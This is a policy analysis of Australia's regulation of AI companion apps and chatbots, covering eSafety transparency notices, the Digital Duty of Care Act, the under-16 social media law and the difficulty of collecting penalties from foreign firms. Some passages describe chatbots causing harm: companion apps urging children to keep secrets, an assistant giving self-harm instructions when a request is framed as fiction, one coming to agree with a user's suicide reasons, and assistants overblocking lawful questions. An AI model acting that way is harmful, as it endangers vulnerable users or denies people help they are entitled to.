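Most of the changes clearly specific to Australia restrict who can use the product. Chai's paywall may keep out many children because they need a way to pay, but it isn't an age check. Nomi's hidden instruction looks most like a worldwide change to the product (level 3), though it still changes the service and not the model.

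It is harder to show that the notices caused these changes. Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025, 13 days after eSafety's notice, that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s across its platform. But the company was also facing American lawsuits over the deaths of young users, which probably mattered much more. Its Australian age checks more plausibly have a local cause, but that may be Australia's industry codes rather than the notice. The codes took effect on 9 March 2026 and require companion services to protect children from sexual and self-harm material.

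In its March 2026 announcement, eSafety listed Chub AI's withdrawal among the developments since the companies received notices, but Chub AI had left 15 days before the notices went out. The formal notice therefore cannot have prompted the exit, though eSafety's earlier contact with the company may well have.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for over US$32 million, subject to court approval. The X ruling may do little to help eSafety hold the buyer to Character.AI's answers. X inherited Twitter's obligations because the two companies merged, whereas a buyer in an American bankruptcy sale usually acquires the assets without most of the seller's liabilities. If the new owner serves Australians,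 Australian law will apply to it directly, but eSafety may have to ask its questions again.

### Checking the answers

eSafety did not run technical tests or independent research to verify what the four companies wrote. Knowingly giving false information to the government can be a crime in Australia, which gives companies a reason to be truthful, but somebody first has to discover the falsehood.

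Some of the answers were easy to check. Anyone with a phone and a test account can find out whether an app asks for proof of age or offers a crisis line to someone who mentions suicide. eSafety has done this kind of user testing on social media platforms under the under-16 account law. eSafety found that Chai's app did not direct users to crisis support, but Chai told eSafety that it passed messages about self-harm to a separate model that offered "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". A few test conversations with Chai might have settled who was right.

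eSafety's own summary also has an error that matters. In one passage, Nomi had no tools to catch self-harm material in the output of 17 per cent of its models. In the description of a chart on the same subject, the figure is 83 per cent. Only Nomi's original answers would resolve this, and eSafety has published only summaries of the responses.

Claims about training data, internal testing and filters are harder to check from outside. A regulator would need company records, interviews with engineers or access to the systems, and staff who could interpret them. Evaluating the models independently would require even deeper access. eSafety's small transparency team would have to do this work for social media, messaging and games as well as AI.

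Sometimes the company doesn't have the answer. eSafety asked how often each safety tool made a wrong prediction. Chub AI had no figures, and Nomi had stopped recording them. Chai rated its tools as high, medium or low, and Character.AI replied that its methods did not translate into such a number. eSafety could therefore count the models with a filter but could not judge whether the filters worked. In its report, a company with a poor filter on every model would look better than one with an excellent filter on most of its models.

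The supply chain is another obstacle. All of Chub AI's models, and about two-thirds of Character.AI's, started as models that other organisations had trained or adapted, so the companion services may not know what data went into them. Chai relied on an unnamed outside partner to host one of its own models and run the safety checks, and reported that the partner checked users' messages but not the model's replies. The law requires a company to answer only as far as it can, so a company that doesn't know can lawfully say so. To learn more, eSafety would have to question the supplier, which may fall outside the Act.

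Reset.Tech Australia, a group that campaigns on digital harms, raised some of these problems before eSafety had questioned any companion service. Its *OSA Review Submission* argued that the notices were too narrow because eSafety could use them to ask only about the expectations, and that the public had to rely on eSafety's summaries. Some of the secrecy has a reason. In the X case, the court sealed the company's answers because they described how it detects child abuse material, and offenders could have used them to avoid detection.

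Australia's September 2026 draft of the duty of care law would have expanded the questions eSafety could ask to include how effective a company's safety measures were, what harms its service caused and how it performed against benchmarks that eSafety specified. The maximum penalty for not answering would have been 12 times higher, or A$9.9 million for a company at the 2025 rate. The draft would also have let eSafety demand documents and question people under oath to check compliance with most of the Act. Under the existing law, eSafety has these powers mainly for investigating complaints and breaches of the industry codes.

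These powers would help most with missing statistics, because if eSafety specified the test, companies could no longer reply that they didn't keep the relevant figure. They would still run the test on their own systems, so the results would be easier to compare but not independent. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* also considered occasional audits of some services, which would come closer to independent checking. Under the draft's timetable, the current notices would remain in use until late 2027.

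### Signs that a notice has worked

The least demanding test of a notice is whether the company answers fully and on time and the public learns something new. The companion notices pass this test reasonably well. X's first report failed it, but X's later answers show that eSafety could get the information with a follow-up letter.

A change in the product is better evidence, if someone other than the company confirms it. eSafety could open test accounts in Australia and in a similar country such as New Zealand, then run the same tests on each before and after a notice. If a safeguard appeared only in Australia, Australian pressure would be the likely cause, although a new code taking effect at the same time could also explain it. If the safeguard appeared in both countries, more people would benefit, but it would be harder to credit eSafety. The best evidence of what caused a worldwide change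 would be a company document or sworn statement explaining why the company made it.

The most important outcome is whether children are safer. In eSafety's survey, which provides a baseline, 3 per cent of children who had used an AI assistant or companion reported that it had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them. If eSafety repeated the survey, that figure could fall for many reasons, but if it did not fall, a company's claim of better filters would be less believable.

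eSafety sent each companion service a one-off notice, so none of the four has to report again. A second round with the same questions would reveal whether Nomi had introduced the age checks it promised and whether Chai's new message filter had lasted.

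## Writing safety duties that cover AI services

A company can answer every question in a transparency notice without changing its chatbot. To make the company change the product, eSafety needs a rule that the company has broken. Australia writes such rules in two ways. Industry codes and standards, which already apply to chatbots, list steps for each part of the online industry. The Digital Duty of Care Act places one general duty on almost every online service to reduce foreseeable harm, but on a slower timetable.

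### How a code comes into force

Under the Online Safety Act, industry drafts the codes first, and eSafety can ask a trade body that represents part of the online industry to prepare one. The bodies behind the current codes include DIGI, which has Google and Meta as members, and associations for telecommunications, games and consumer electronics. None of them is an association of AI developers.

The drafters must publish the code for at least 30 days, consider the comments and consult the regulator, eSafety. The regulator then registers the code if it contains appropriate safeguards for the community. If a draft falls short, eSafety can write a binding standard instead, as it did for messaging services.

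A company that breaches a code risks a fine only if it then disobeys a direction to comply, which is a formal order from eSafety to meet the code. A standard, by contrast, binds companies from the day it takes effect, with no direction needed first.

Codes also borrow their content categories from the classification scheme for films and games, which matters for chatbots. Companies can therefore draw on decades of decisions about what counts as, say, high-impact violence. Using these categories also ties the rules to single pieces of material.

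The process is slow. eSafety requested the Age-Restricted Material Codes in July 2024 and registered the ones that cover chatbots in September 2025. Those took effect on 9 March 2026, 20 months after the request. Parliament doesn't vote on codes, although an Australian Senate committee examined one in *Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025).

### What the codes and standards require of chatbots

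Two sets of rules apply to a typical chatbot. The older set covers the worst content, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror material. In 2023 eSafety rejected the industry's draft rules for designated internet services, which include most chatbots, and its own standard took effect in December 2024. Under that standard, a generative AI service is high-impact unless the provider's controls make the risk of producing such content immaterial. Providers of high-impact services must test their models for this risk and adjust them. Few other Australian rules mention models directly.

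The Age-Restricted Material Codes cover pornography, high-impact violence, and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, all of which adults may lawfully see. The provider of a chatbot that could produce such content must assess the risk and keep the content away from Australian children. Broadly, it can check users' ages or stop the chatbot from producing the material. Asking users to tick a box saying they are 18 is not enough.

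These rules are fairly easy to test. An investigator can open an account, pose as a 14-year-old and ask for pornography. The rules work less well when the harm builds up over many messages. A companion app could spend weeks urging a lonely child to stay up late and keep secrets from her parents without producing anything that a film classifier would restrict.

The researcher Rys Farthing told an earlier Senate inquiry that regulation concentrated on sorting content and users and neglected "how platforms engineer risk" (Parliament of Australia, *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*). Farthing thought Australia could address both at once, but the government chose to replace one approach with the other.

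### How the duty of care became law

The government published a draft on 8 September 2026 and took comments for two weeks. The House of Representatives had passed an amended bill by 29 October, according to MacroBusiness' *Labor's internet censorship bill passes lower house* (2026). A Senate committee reported on 20 November. Four days later the government made a deal with the Greens, a minor party whose votes it needed in the Senate, and on 25 November the bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House by 97 to 43, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The process took 78 days from draft to final vote.

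The bill changed a good deal along the way:

| Point | September draft | By the final vote |
|---|---|---|
| Core duty | Ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable" | "Take appropriate action to ensure" one |
| Simulated intimacy | Not on the list of design features | House amendment on chatbots that simulate intimacy |
| Exclusions | Private communications between consenting adults | A separate category of excluded material |
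| Users' right to sue | None | Added in the deal with the Greens |
| Maximum penalty | A$109 million | Up to 5 per cent of global revenue |

### What the duty requires

Under the Act, services must protect everyone in Australia from "seriously harmful material and conduct" and give extra protection to under-18s. The Parliament of Australia's September draft defined that term with a list of 12 kinds of material and conduct, including child sexual abuse, explicit threats of violence, support for terrorism, and encouragement of suicide or self-harm. A shorter list for children added pornography, bullying, eating disorder content and anything else that could seriously harm a child.

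For children, the draft also went beyond content to "harms associated with the operation of design features". This is the biggest departure from the codes, because a regulator could object to how a product works even if every message in it was acceptable. The draft's examples of design features, including endless feeds, view counts and disappearing posts, came from social media. A chatbot that calls itself a child's girlfriend can work without any of these. The list was open-ended, so a court might have counted simulated intimacy, but the October amendment dealt with it expressly.

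Providers must also assess their risks in writing every year. In the draft, an assessment had to identify all reasonably foreseeable risks, the features that caused them and the people they might affect. It also had to record how well the provider expected each safeguard to work, and why. The provider had to repeat the assessment before any change to the service that could add new risks, keep the record for six years and hand it over within 30 days if eSafety asked. Failing to do the assessment or act on it was itself a breach of the duty.

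Requiring companies to write down why they believe a filter works, before anyone asks, would help with gaps like the missing error rates at Chub AI and Nomi.

### How much safety is enough

No chatbot is perfectly safe, so the strength of a safety duty depends on how much effort the law demands. The draft defined "reasonably practicable" almost word for word as Australian workplace safety law does. A court would weigh how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, what the company knew or should have known, and which remedies were available and suitable. Only then would it consider cost, including whether the cost was "grossly disproportionate to the risk". The draft added one factor that workplace law doesn't have, the effect on users' privacy.

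Suppose a company learns that its assistant gives instructions for self-harm when a user presents the request as fiction. The harm is severe, the company knows about it, and a better filter exists. Under the draft's test, the price of the filter would rarely excuse the company for failing to act. The loss of privacy might excuse it if the only remedy were for staff to read every private conversation.

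A small Australian market share would help a foreign developer less than it might expect, because the draft compared cost with risk and did not mention Australian revenue. But fewer Australian users means fewer people at risk, and the minister could exempt services that Australians barely use.

The final wording is different. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes the obligation as to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment". The bill before the Senate committee still had a list of matters to weigh, and the Parliament of Australia's report on that inquiry covers disputes over privacy, cost and the clarity of the standard. "Appropriate" is looser than "reasonably practicable", which courts have applied to employers for many years. The closer the new test is to the old one, the more useful those decisions will be.

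### The right to sue

The Greens' amendments gave users a private right of action, which lets people harmed by a breach seek damages without waiting for eSafety. Information Age reports that the right covers AI services as well as social media, and *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) describes new avenues to compensation for users. Johnson and Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had opposed the idea in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* (2026), warning that it would lead to frivolous lawsuits.

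This could be the most important change in the Act for a regulator with about 14 lawyers. eSafety can run only a few large cases at once, and private claimants don't draw on its budget. Foreign courts are also usually more willing to enforce an award of damages than another government's fine. In American litigation, Information Age reports, Meta agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several US states that it had targeted young users with features designed to keep them engaged. By comparison, X's penalty for its incomplete transparency report was A$650,000.

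But the American states were suing an American company at home. An Australian family would have to show that a particular failure caused a particular injury, and the company's records would be overseas. Suicide and eating disorders have many causes, so a chatbot's part in them is hard to isolate. Class actions and a few well-funded test cases seem more likely than the flood of lawsuits that critics fear.

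### When the duty starts

Under the draft, new takedown powers, including orders to app stores and search engines to remove apps made for generating fake nudes, would begin the day after the law received assent. The duty of care would replace the codes a year later, in late 2027, so the codes remain the main rules for chatbots until then. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) notes that the new regime also replaces the Basic Online Safety Expectations, on which today's transparency notices depend.

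Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, and the duty may have been in force for only a few months by then. Companies will take that into account when deciding how much to spend on compliance. Repeal would also leave a gap unless Parliament restored the codes, which would already be gone.

### A general-purpose assistant

The table considers a hypothetical frontier developer that offers the same assistant worldwide. The assistant writes text, makes images and remembers earlier conversations. It has a few hundred thousand Australian users, some of them under 18. The table lists the developer's main duties and whether it could meet them with a geoblocked version, meaning one that differs only for users in Australia. Where the final Act's details matter, the table follows the September draft.

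| Duty | Source | Could a geoblocked version satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pornography and self-harm or eating disorder content from under-18s | Codes now, the Act later | Yes, with age checks or stricter filters |
| Prevent child abuse and pro-terror material | 2024 standard now, the Act later | Yes, though most developers block it everywhere |
| Assess risks in writing each year | The Act | Yes, because the assessment covers risk in Australia |
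| Assess a change before making it | The Act | Yes, but the Australian release may have to wait |
| Reduce the risks it finds | The Act | Mostly, unless the cause lies in the model |
| Protect children from harmful design, including simulated intimacy | The Act | Yes, with different settings for young Australians |
| Let users control certain features | The Act, for services the minister names | Yes |
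| Handle complaints | The Act, for services eSafety names | Yes |

Almost everything on the list is a local obligation that a developer could meet with an Australian settings file, an age check and a compliance team. That largely avoids the comity objection from the bishop case, but it also means that compliance alone would usually get a regulator only to level 2.

Two rows are more demanding. Frontier developers replace their models several times a year, and each replacement is a change that could add risks, so the draft would require an Australian assessment before each switch. A well-organised company would do this alongside its own safety testing, but a hurried one might release the model in Australia a few weeks late.

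The other duty is to reduce risks that originate in the model. Some failures build up over a long conversation, such as an assistant gradually coming to agree with a user's reasons for suicide. A filter that checks one message at a time may miss this. The reliable remedy could be more training, but no developer would want to maintain a separate model for the roughly one per cent of its users in Australia. The developer would have to retrain the model for everyone, switch off long conversations in Australia or argue that the law did not require retraining. The last two options are cheaper, so the duty could lead to a worldwide change but probably would not.

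Developers would be more likely to comply with an Australian duty of care if other countries had similar laws. The Office of Impact Analysis records the argument that a duty of care would bring Australia closer to other major regimes and reduce costs for companies that operate internationally. A developer that already writes risk assessments for Europe could reuse much of that work, and it would have more reason to build a safeguard that several regulators want.

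### Is "harm" too vague?

The Coalition, the conservative opposition, fought the bill mainly over free speech. The Liberal Party of Australia argued in *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* that protecting children could not be an excuse to give politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech, and that the draft left too much to the communications minister. Senator Sarah Henderson later told the Senate that the bill rested on "undefined concepts of harm", and Taylor called it "a blank check for political censorship". Technology interests made a more practical complaint. Johnson and Ambrose argued that overly broad definitions would make it hard for companies to know how to comply, and the US ambassador also objected to "vaguely defined" harms.

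The draft listed the material it covered, so "undefined" is the wrong description, but some items on the list are very broad. One covered material that provides instruction for committing "a criminal offence", with no minimum level of seriousness. Another covered instruction in illicit drug use. If an assistant tells an adult how to test a pill for fentanyl, that could be life-saving advice or a breach of the drug-use item, depending on who reads it.

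Safety duties can make companies overcautious, because a company can face a very large penalty for letting harmful material through and normally faces none for blocking lawful material. Chatbots make this problem worse because overblocking is harder to notice. The author of a deleted social media post can complain, but a user whose question an assistant declines may not know that it would have been answered in another country. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid refusing too much, since people abandon assistants that do, but this protects popular questions better than unusual ones.

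The government's best reply is the changes to the text. By November the bill had a category of excluded material, under which the Senate committee considered public health and harm reduction material, public interest material and religious material. An exclusion for harm reduction would cover the pill-testing example. The draft already required the minister to seek and consider the Commissioner's advice before adding new kinds of harm, and either house of Parliament can normally overturn a ministerial instrument of this kind. Albanese instead defended the law as protecting children by "placing the onus on the tech platforms".

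Inman Grant has long made a similar case by comparing online safety features to seat belts, which carmakers once resisted. The comparison works for age checks and addictive feeds but is weaker for speech, where safety measures depend on judging what someone means.

Britain's government faced the same objection, and in 2022 it dropped duties over content that was legal but harmful to adults from what became the Online Safety Act, while keeping them for children. Australia did not make this distinction, although its list for adults mostly describes conduct that is already criminal or close to it. The objection is therefore strongest against the items on that list furthest from criminal conduct and the minister's power to extend the list, and weakest against the duties towards children. Guidelines from eSafety with worked examples for chatbots would settle more of this than the wording of Australia's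 Act can.

### Is the duty too narrow?

Some academics instead criticised the bill as too narrow. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) pointed out that risk assessments under the draft could in theory cover any type of risk. But the duty itself is to provide a "safe online environment", which the draft defined as protection from harmful content and conduct. UTS saw little to suggest that companies would have to deal with risks to democracy, elections, media freedom or fundamental rights, which are central to the European Union's Digital Services Act. It considered a broader bill very unlikely while conservative parties were attacking even this one as a threat to free speech.

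The Australia Institute, a progressive think tank, warned that the bill could unintentionally greenlight racism online. That worry may come from the draft's list for children, which included hostility towards women but had no equivalent item for race.

Because the adult list is narrow, an AI assistant may do serious damage by strengthening an adult's delusions, encouraging emotional dependence or giving bad medical advice without producing anything on the list. A child has more protection, because the children's list had a catch-all for serious harm. The draft's exception for private conversations covered lawful communications "solely between consenting adults". A chatbot is not an adult, so an adult's private role-play with a companion app would apparently remain within the duty.

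This criticism is compatible with the Coalition's, since a list can leave out important harms and still be unclear about the ones it includes. Adding elections or democratic debate would meet the academics' concern but strengthen the free speech objection, because officials would then be judging companies on how they handle politics.

### What the Act does not cover

The duty applies to services, so it does not cover the training of a model or a developer's internal use of one. If a company trains a system with dangerous abilities and uses it only to speed up its own research, the system has no Australian users and the duty doesn't arise, however serious the risk. The Act also doesn't regulate how developers protect models from theft or require them to test for loss of human control before release.

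The duty covers some dangerous abilities once the public can use them. An assistant that explains how to build a bomb gives instructions for a crime, and the provider would have to assess and reduce that risk for Australian users. But the duty applies to what the assistant tells people, so the developer could comply by filtering the answers without removing the ability from the model. When the 2024 standard lapses, so will its express requirement to test and adjust models, unless eSafety uses its powers over risk assessments to restore something similar.

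## Making large companies comply and pay penalties

The duty of care does not begin until late 2027, so the best guide to how large foreign companies will respond to it is the under-16 account law. That law doesn't cover ordinary chatbots, but since 10 December 2025 eSafety has had to enforce it against some of the world's richest companies, including Google and Meta, despite opposition from much of the industry. A year of figures is now available.

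### Accounts removed

The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. Children and their parents face no penalty, and a child may still watch videos without logging in. eSafety has no power to declare which services fall under the law, so companies decide for themselves and a court settles any dispute. In November 2025 eSafety listed ten services that it thought the law covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), eSafety's March compliance update, reports that all ten promised to take steps to comply, even those that disputed the listing or were challenging the law in court.

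By mid-December 2025 the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by March 2026 they had reported more than 300,000 others. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been spare or inactive. eSafety warned against inferring compliance from the totals, because compliance depends on whether a platform's systems keep children out.

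In August, Meta reported that it had cut off more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it judged to belong to under-16s (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). By 6 December the figure was 1,536,000 (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026). Meta credited AI that looks for underage users, easier reporting for parents and stronger blocks on repeat sign-ups. In the same months, the government doubled the maximum penalty and the communications minister said she expected to see Meta in court, so outside pressure may have contributed. The total could also have grown because the same children kept opening new accounts.

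### Children who kept their accounts

eSafety has surveyed both parents and children, and the two groups gave noticeably different answers.

| Measure | Before the law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who reported that their child (8 to 15) had an account | 49.7% | 31.3% (January–February 2026) |
| Children (10 to 15) who had an account | 52.4% | 42.1% (March–April 2026) |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% (March–April 2026) |

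Parents reported that more than a third of the children who had accounts had lost them, while the children's own answers put it at about a fifth. The surveys covered different ages, but the last row suggests another explanation for the gap, that some children kept their accounts and stopped telling their parents. The children's figures, from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), are probably more accurate.

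Use fell even less than account ownership. In the same survey, 81.5 per cent of children had used one of the ten platforms in the previous four weeks (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, 2026). Roughly four in ten children were therefore using a platform without an account of their own, which the law allows. Another study found that 85 per cent of 12- to 15-year-olds were still on social media six months after the law began (described in Stanciuc, *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, 2026).

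When asked why they still had accounts, half of the children (50.2 per cent) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2 per cent said it had estimated their age wrongly. Some 37.1 per cent had falsely listed their age as 16 or over. Few needed a VPN or a parent's help. In the first months, companies' failure to check ages was therefore a bigger problem than children's evasion. An AI company under a similar rule could also choose not to check, and a regulator could detect this just as easily by asking users.

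### From concerns to a court case

On 31 March 2026 eSafety said in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* that it had "significant concerns" about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Its update described several practices without naming the platform responsible for each. Some platforms had invited children who had already declared an age under 16 to take an age check. Some let a child repeat the same check until it gave a result of 16 or over. Parents often could not find a working way to report an underage account.

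Allowing repeated attempts can make a fairly good age check much less effective. Suppose a tool that estimates age from a selfie wrongly passes a 14-year-old one time in five. If each attempt were independent, a child with three tries would get through almost half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). Real attempts are less independent, since the same face tends to produce similar estimates, but children can change the lighting or use an older sibling's face.

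None of this established a breach. There is no checklist for "reasonable steps". eSafety explained that it must review everything a platform did, in light of what was technically feasible, and that a court would make the final decision. This work is slow, and eSafety had already sent 23 legally enforceable notices and held 16 meetings with the main platforms. It aimed to decide on enforcement action by the middle of 2026. By 20 October, more than ten months after the law began, it had not filed a case. Communications Minister Anika Wells told Bloomberg that she expected eSafety to take all five services to the Federal Court.

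Reddit has also asked the High Court, Australia's highest court, to strike down the law, and the court heard argument in November. The government's lawyer defended the ban as a modest and justified limit on political expression. If Reddit wins, any penalty case under the law could end, however strong eSafety's evidence is.

### More money and more evidence

The government responded to the disappointing figures with a second law, the Online Safety Amendment (Strengthening Enforcement for the Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2026. It announced the bill in late June, and the House of Representatives passed it on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*). The Senate then sent it to an eight-week inquiry (Maguire 2026, *Australian bill strengthening under-16 social media ban delayed for inquiry*), and the committee backed it in August (So 2026, *Senate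 committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). The bill had become law by 20 October, since Wells was by then describing the new powers as ones the Commissioner already had.

The bill doubled the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on Bloomberg, gives the new maximum as A$109.2 million. The difference is probably due to indexation, since both figures equal 300,000 penalty units, at A$330 a unit for the lower and A$364 for the higher.

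The wider investigation powers may matter more than the penalties. eSafety can now demand documents, such as board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*), and question a platform's current and former employees. It can also demand information from app stores and age-check providers, which the Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law* presented as a way to test platforms' claims. Whether a company acted reasonably depends on what it knew and which options it rejected, and that evidence is mostly in its internal records. If a manager rejected a product team's proposal to check the age of every Australian user because it would drive users away, an email recording that decision could be more useful to eSafety than any survey.

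The Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, objected in *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) that the bill would permit "regulatory fishing expeditions". The worry is fair because eSafety can use such powers before it has proved anything. But Australia's competition and consumer regulator has had similar powers for decades, and without them it's hard to see how an outsider could prove that a company had failed to take reasonable steps.

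### Maximum penalties and actual ones

The maximum penalties in Australian online safety law have risen much faster than the penalties that courts have imposed.

| Breach | Maximum for a company | Largest court penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to answer a transparency notice | A$687,500 in early 2023, A$825,000 by 2025 | A$650,000 (X) |
| Under-16 law, when it began | A$49.5 million | None |
| Under-16 law, after the 2026 amendment | A$109.2 million | None |
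| Duty of care, as the government proposed it | A$109 million | Never in force |
| Duty of care, as Parliament passed it | Up to 5% of global revenue | None, as the duty has not begun |

McGuirk (2026) reported in *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* that the Greens secured the change to penalties based on a share of revenue. It is unclear whether this change extends to the under-16 law. Even if it does, courts normally apply the maximum in force at the time of the breach, so most of what the five platforms did in the law's first year would fall under the old maximum of A$49.5 million.

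X's penalty was close to its maximum, but that maximum was small and the two sides had agreed on the amount. Cases from other Australian regulators are a better guide to large penalties. In 2022 the Federal Court ordered Google to pay A$60 million for misleading Android users about location data, and in 2023 it ordered two Meta subsidiaries to pay A$20 million over an app that collected users' data. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the main purpose of a civil penalty is deterrence and that a judge need not save the maximum for the worst conduct. That ruling favours larger penalties against rich companies, but a first penalty for breaching the under-16 law is still more likely to be in the tens of millions than near A$109 million.

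### Collecting from a company with Australian assets

A civil penalty becomes a debt to the Australian government, which can collect it as any creditor collects a court debt. The court can order a bank to hand over money from the company's account, or order a customer who owes the company money to pay the government instead. It can also have the company's property seized and sold. Large companies that want to stay in Australia rarely make these measures necessary.

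A penalty binds the company that broke the law, which for a global service is often a parent in California or an affiliate in Ireland or Singapore. The Australian subsidiary is a separate legal person that may only sell advertising or lobby politicians, so the government can't simply take the penalty from its bank account. But a court can usually reach the parent's shares in the subsidiary and any money the subsidiary owes the parent, such as the proceeds of Australian advertising sales, because both are property in Australia.

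An AI company without an Australian subsidiary may still have assets in Australia. If Australians pay for its chatbot through an app store or card processor with an Australian arm, that arm may owe the developer money that a court could intercept. The order would catch only what was owed at the time, and the developer could then change its payment arrangements. Valve, the American company behind the Steam games store, had no Australian office when the Federal Court imposed a A$3 million penalty on it in 2016 for misleading customers about refunds. But it had servers and many customers in the country, and it fought the case through the Australian courts.

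### Collecting from a company without them

If a company has no assets in Australia, the government needs a foreign court to enforce the penalty, and most will refuse. New Zealand is the main exception because a treaty lets each country's courts enforce many of the other's civil penalties, but hardly any AI companies keep their money there.

Chief Justice John Marshall stated the American rule for the US Supreme Court in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the court explained that a law is penal if it punishes a wrong against the public rather than giving a remedy to a person who suffered harm. A penalty that goes to the government for breaking a safety law is penal under this test. Most US states have also adopted a model statute on foreign money judgments, which excludes fines and other penalties. A state court could in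 theory still choose to enforce one, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on that.

Courts in the United States do not enforce other countries' penalties, so an American court would refuse to collect an Australian penalty for a chatbot's missing age checks, just as it would refuse to collect an Australian parking fine. This rule is separate from free speech protections.

Congress passed the SPEECH Act in 2010 because American authors were losing libel cases in England, where the law favoured claimants, and then facing attempts to collect in the United States. Under the Act, an American court may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protects speech at least as well as the First Amendment does, or the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. A judgment against an online service must also be consistent with Section 230, the law that Google used against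 the Canadian order. The defendant can ask an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable before anyone tries to collect.

The SPEECH Act covers defamation and similar claims, including some about emotional distress, so it adds little protection against a regulator's fine, which US courts already refuse to enforce. It matters more to private claimants. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had wrongly described him as having gone to prison for bribery. If he had sued in Australia and won, he would have had to meet the Act's requirements before a US court would help him collect.

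### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain has tried to fine a company that has no local business and refuses to pay. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its global revenue, whichever is higher. In April 2025 it asked several services for records of how they had assessed the risk of illegal content. 4chan, an American message board known for its lack of moderation, did not reply. Ofcom opened a formal investigation in June and then proposed a fine of £20,000 for ignoring its requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *4chan and Kiwifarms plead the first, the fourth and the fifth amendments* (2025).

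4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, told the BBC that Ofcom's notices "create no legal obligations in the United States" and that the site would not pay (The Express Tribune, *4chan refuses UK online safety fines*, 2025). In late August 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that they had no operations in the UK and that the fines were foreign judgments that would restrict speech (Court Watch, *4chan and Kiwi Farms sue the UK over its age verification law*). In October Ofcom made the £20,000 fine final and added £100 a day for up to 60 days, for a maximum of £26,000.

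Ofcom asked the American court to dismiss the suit, claiming immunity as part of a foreign state. The forums replied that immunity does not cover commercial activity, and that only private parties may lawfully moderate content in the United States. According to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*, published on Mondaq, Ofcom answered that its regulatory work was sovereign whatever the US constitution allowed. The court had not ruled on the motion when the article was written. Three days after filing the motion, Ofcom told 4chan that it was expanding its investigation.

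A ruling for Ofcom on immunity would not make British fines easier to collect, but if the court rules for the forums, every foreign regulator that sends notices to American companies could face suits in American courts. Ofcom's American legal bills probably already exceed its first fine against 4chan, and a regulator of eSafety's size would find such bills much harder to afford.

4chan is a poor guide to how OpenAI or Google would respond to a regulator, because it has no British office, has few advertisers who care what a regulator thinks, and gains attention from defying one. It is a much better guide to how a small companion app run from one American city would respond. Companies that leave Britain to avoid the Act may also return. Taylor Wessing noted that Kiwi Farms first blocked British users to escape the Act and later let them back in.

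The free-speech part of 4chan's defence may be weaker for AI companies. American law strongly protects 4chan's publication of what its users write, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit over her son's death, declined at that stage to treat Character.AI's output as speech. The older rule against enforcing foreign penalties applies whether or not the replies are protected.

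### What a penalty is worth to the company

A company deciding whether to comply may care less about the maximum penalty than about what it expects to pay. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers and adjusts for delay:

Expected penalty = chance of a penalty × likely amount × share collected ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of years before the company pays and *r* is the return it could earn on the money meanwhile. The inputs below are assumptions, based partly on the Australian record. X paid about three years after its breach. eSafety took formal action over four of 35 transparency notices and has won one penalty under them, so a 25 per cent chance of a penalty is generous, though reasonable for a large company in an area eSafety has made a priority. The assumed penalty of A$33 million is about 30 per cent of the current maximum under the under-16 law, and a little over half of what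 Google paid in 2022. The assumed return is 10 per cent a year.

| | Australian assets, A$109.2 million maximum | No Australian assets, same maximum | Australian assets, 5% of revenue maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a penalty | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Likely amount | A$33 million | A$33 million | A$125 million |
| Share collected | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Years of delay | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected penalty | A$5.9 million | A$0.3 million | A$22.3 million |

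The last column assumes that a company has global revenue of A$50 billion, making its maximum fine A$2.5 billion (5 per cent), and that a court imposes a twentieth of the maximum. The maximum fine could be several times what the company earns in Australia in a year, which would give it a reason to consider leaving.

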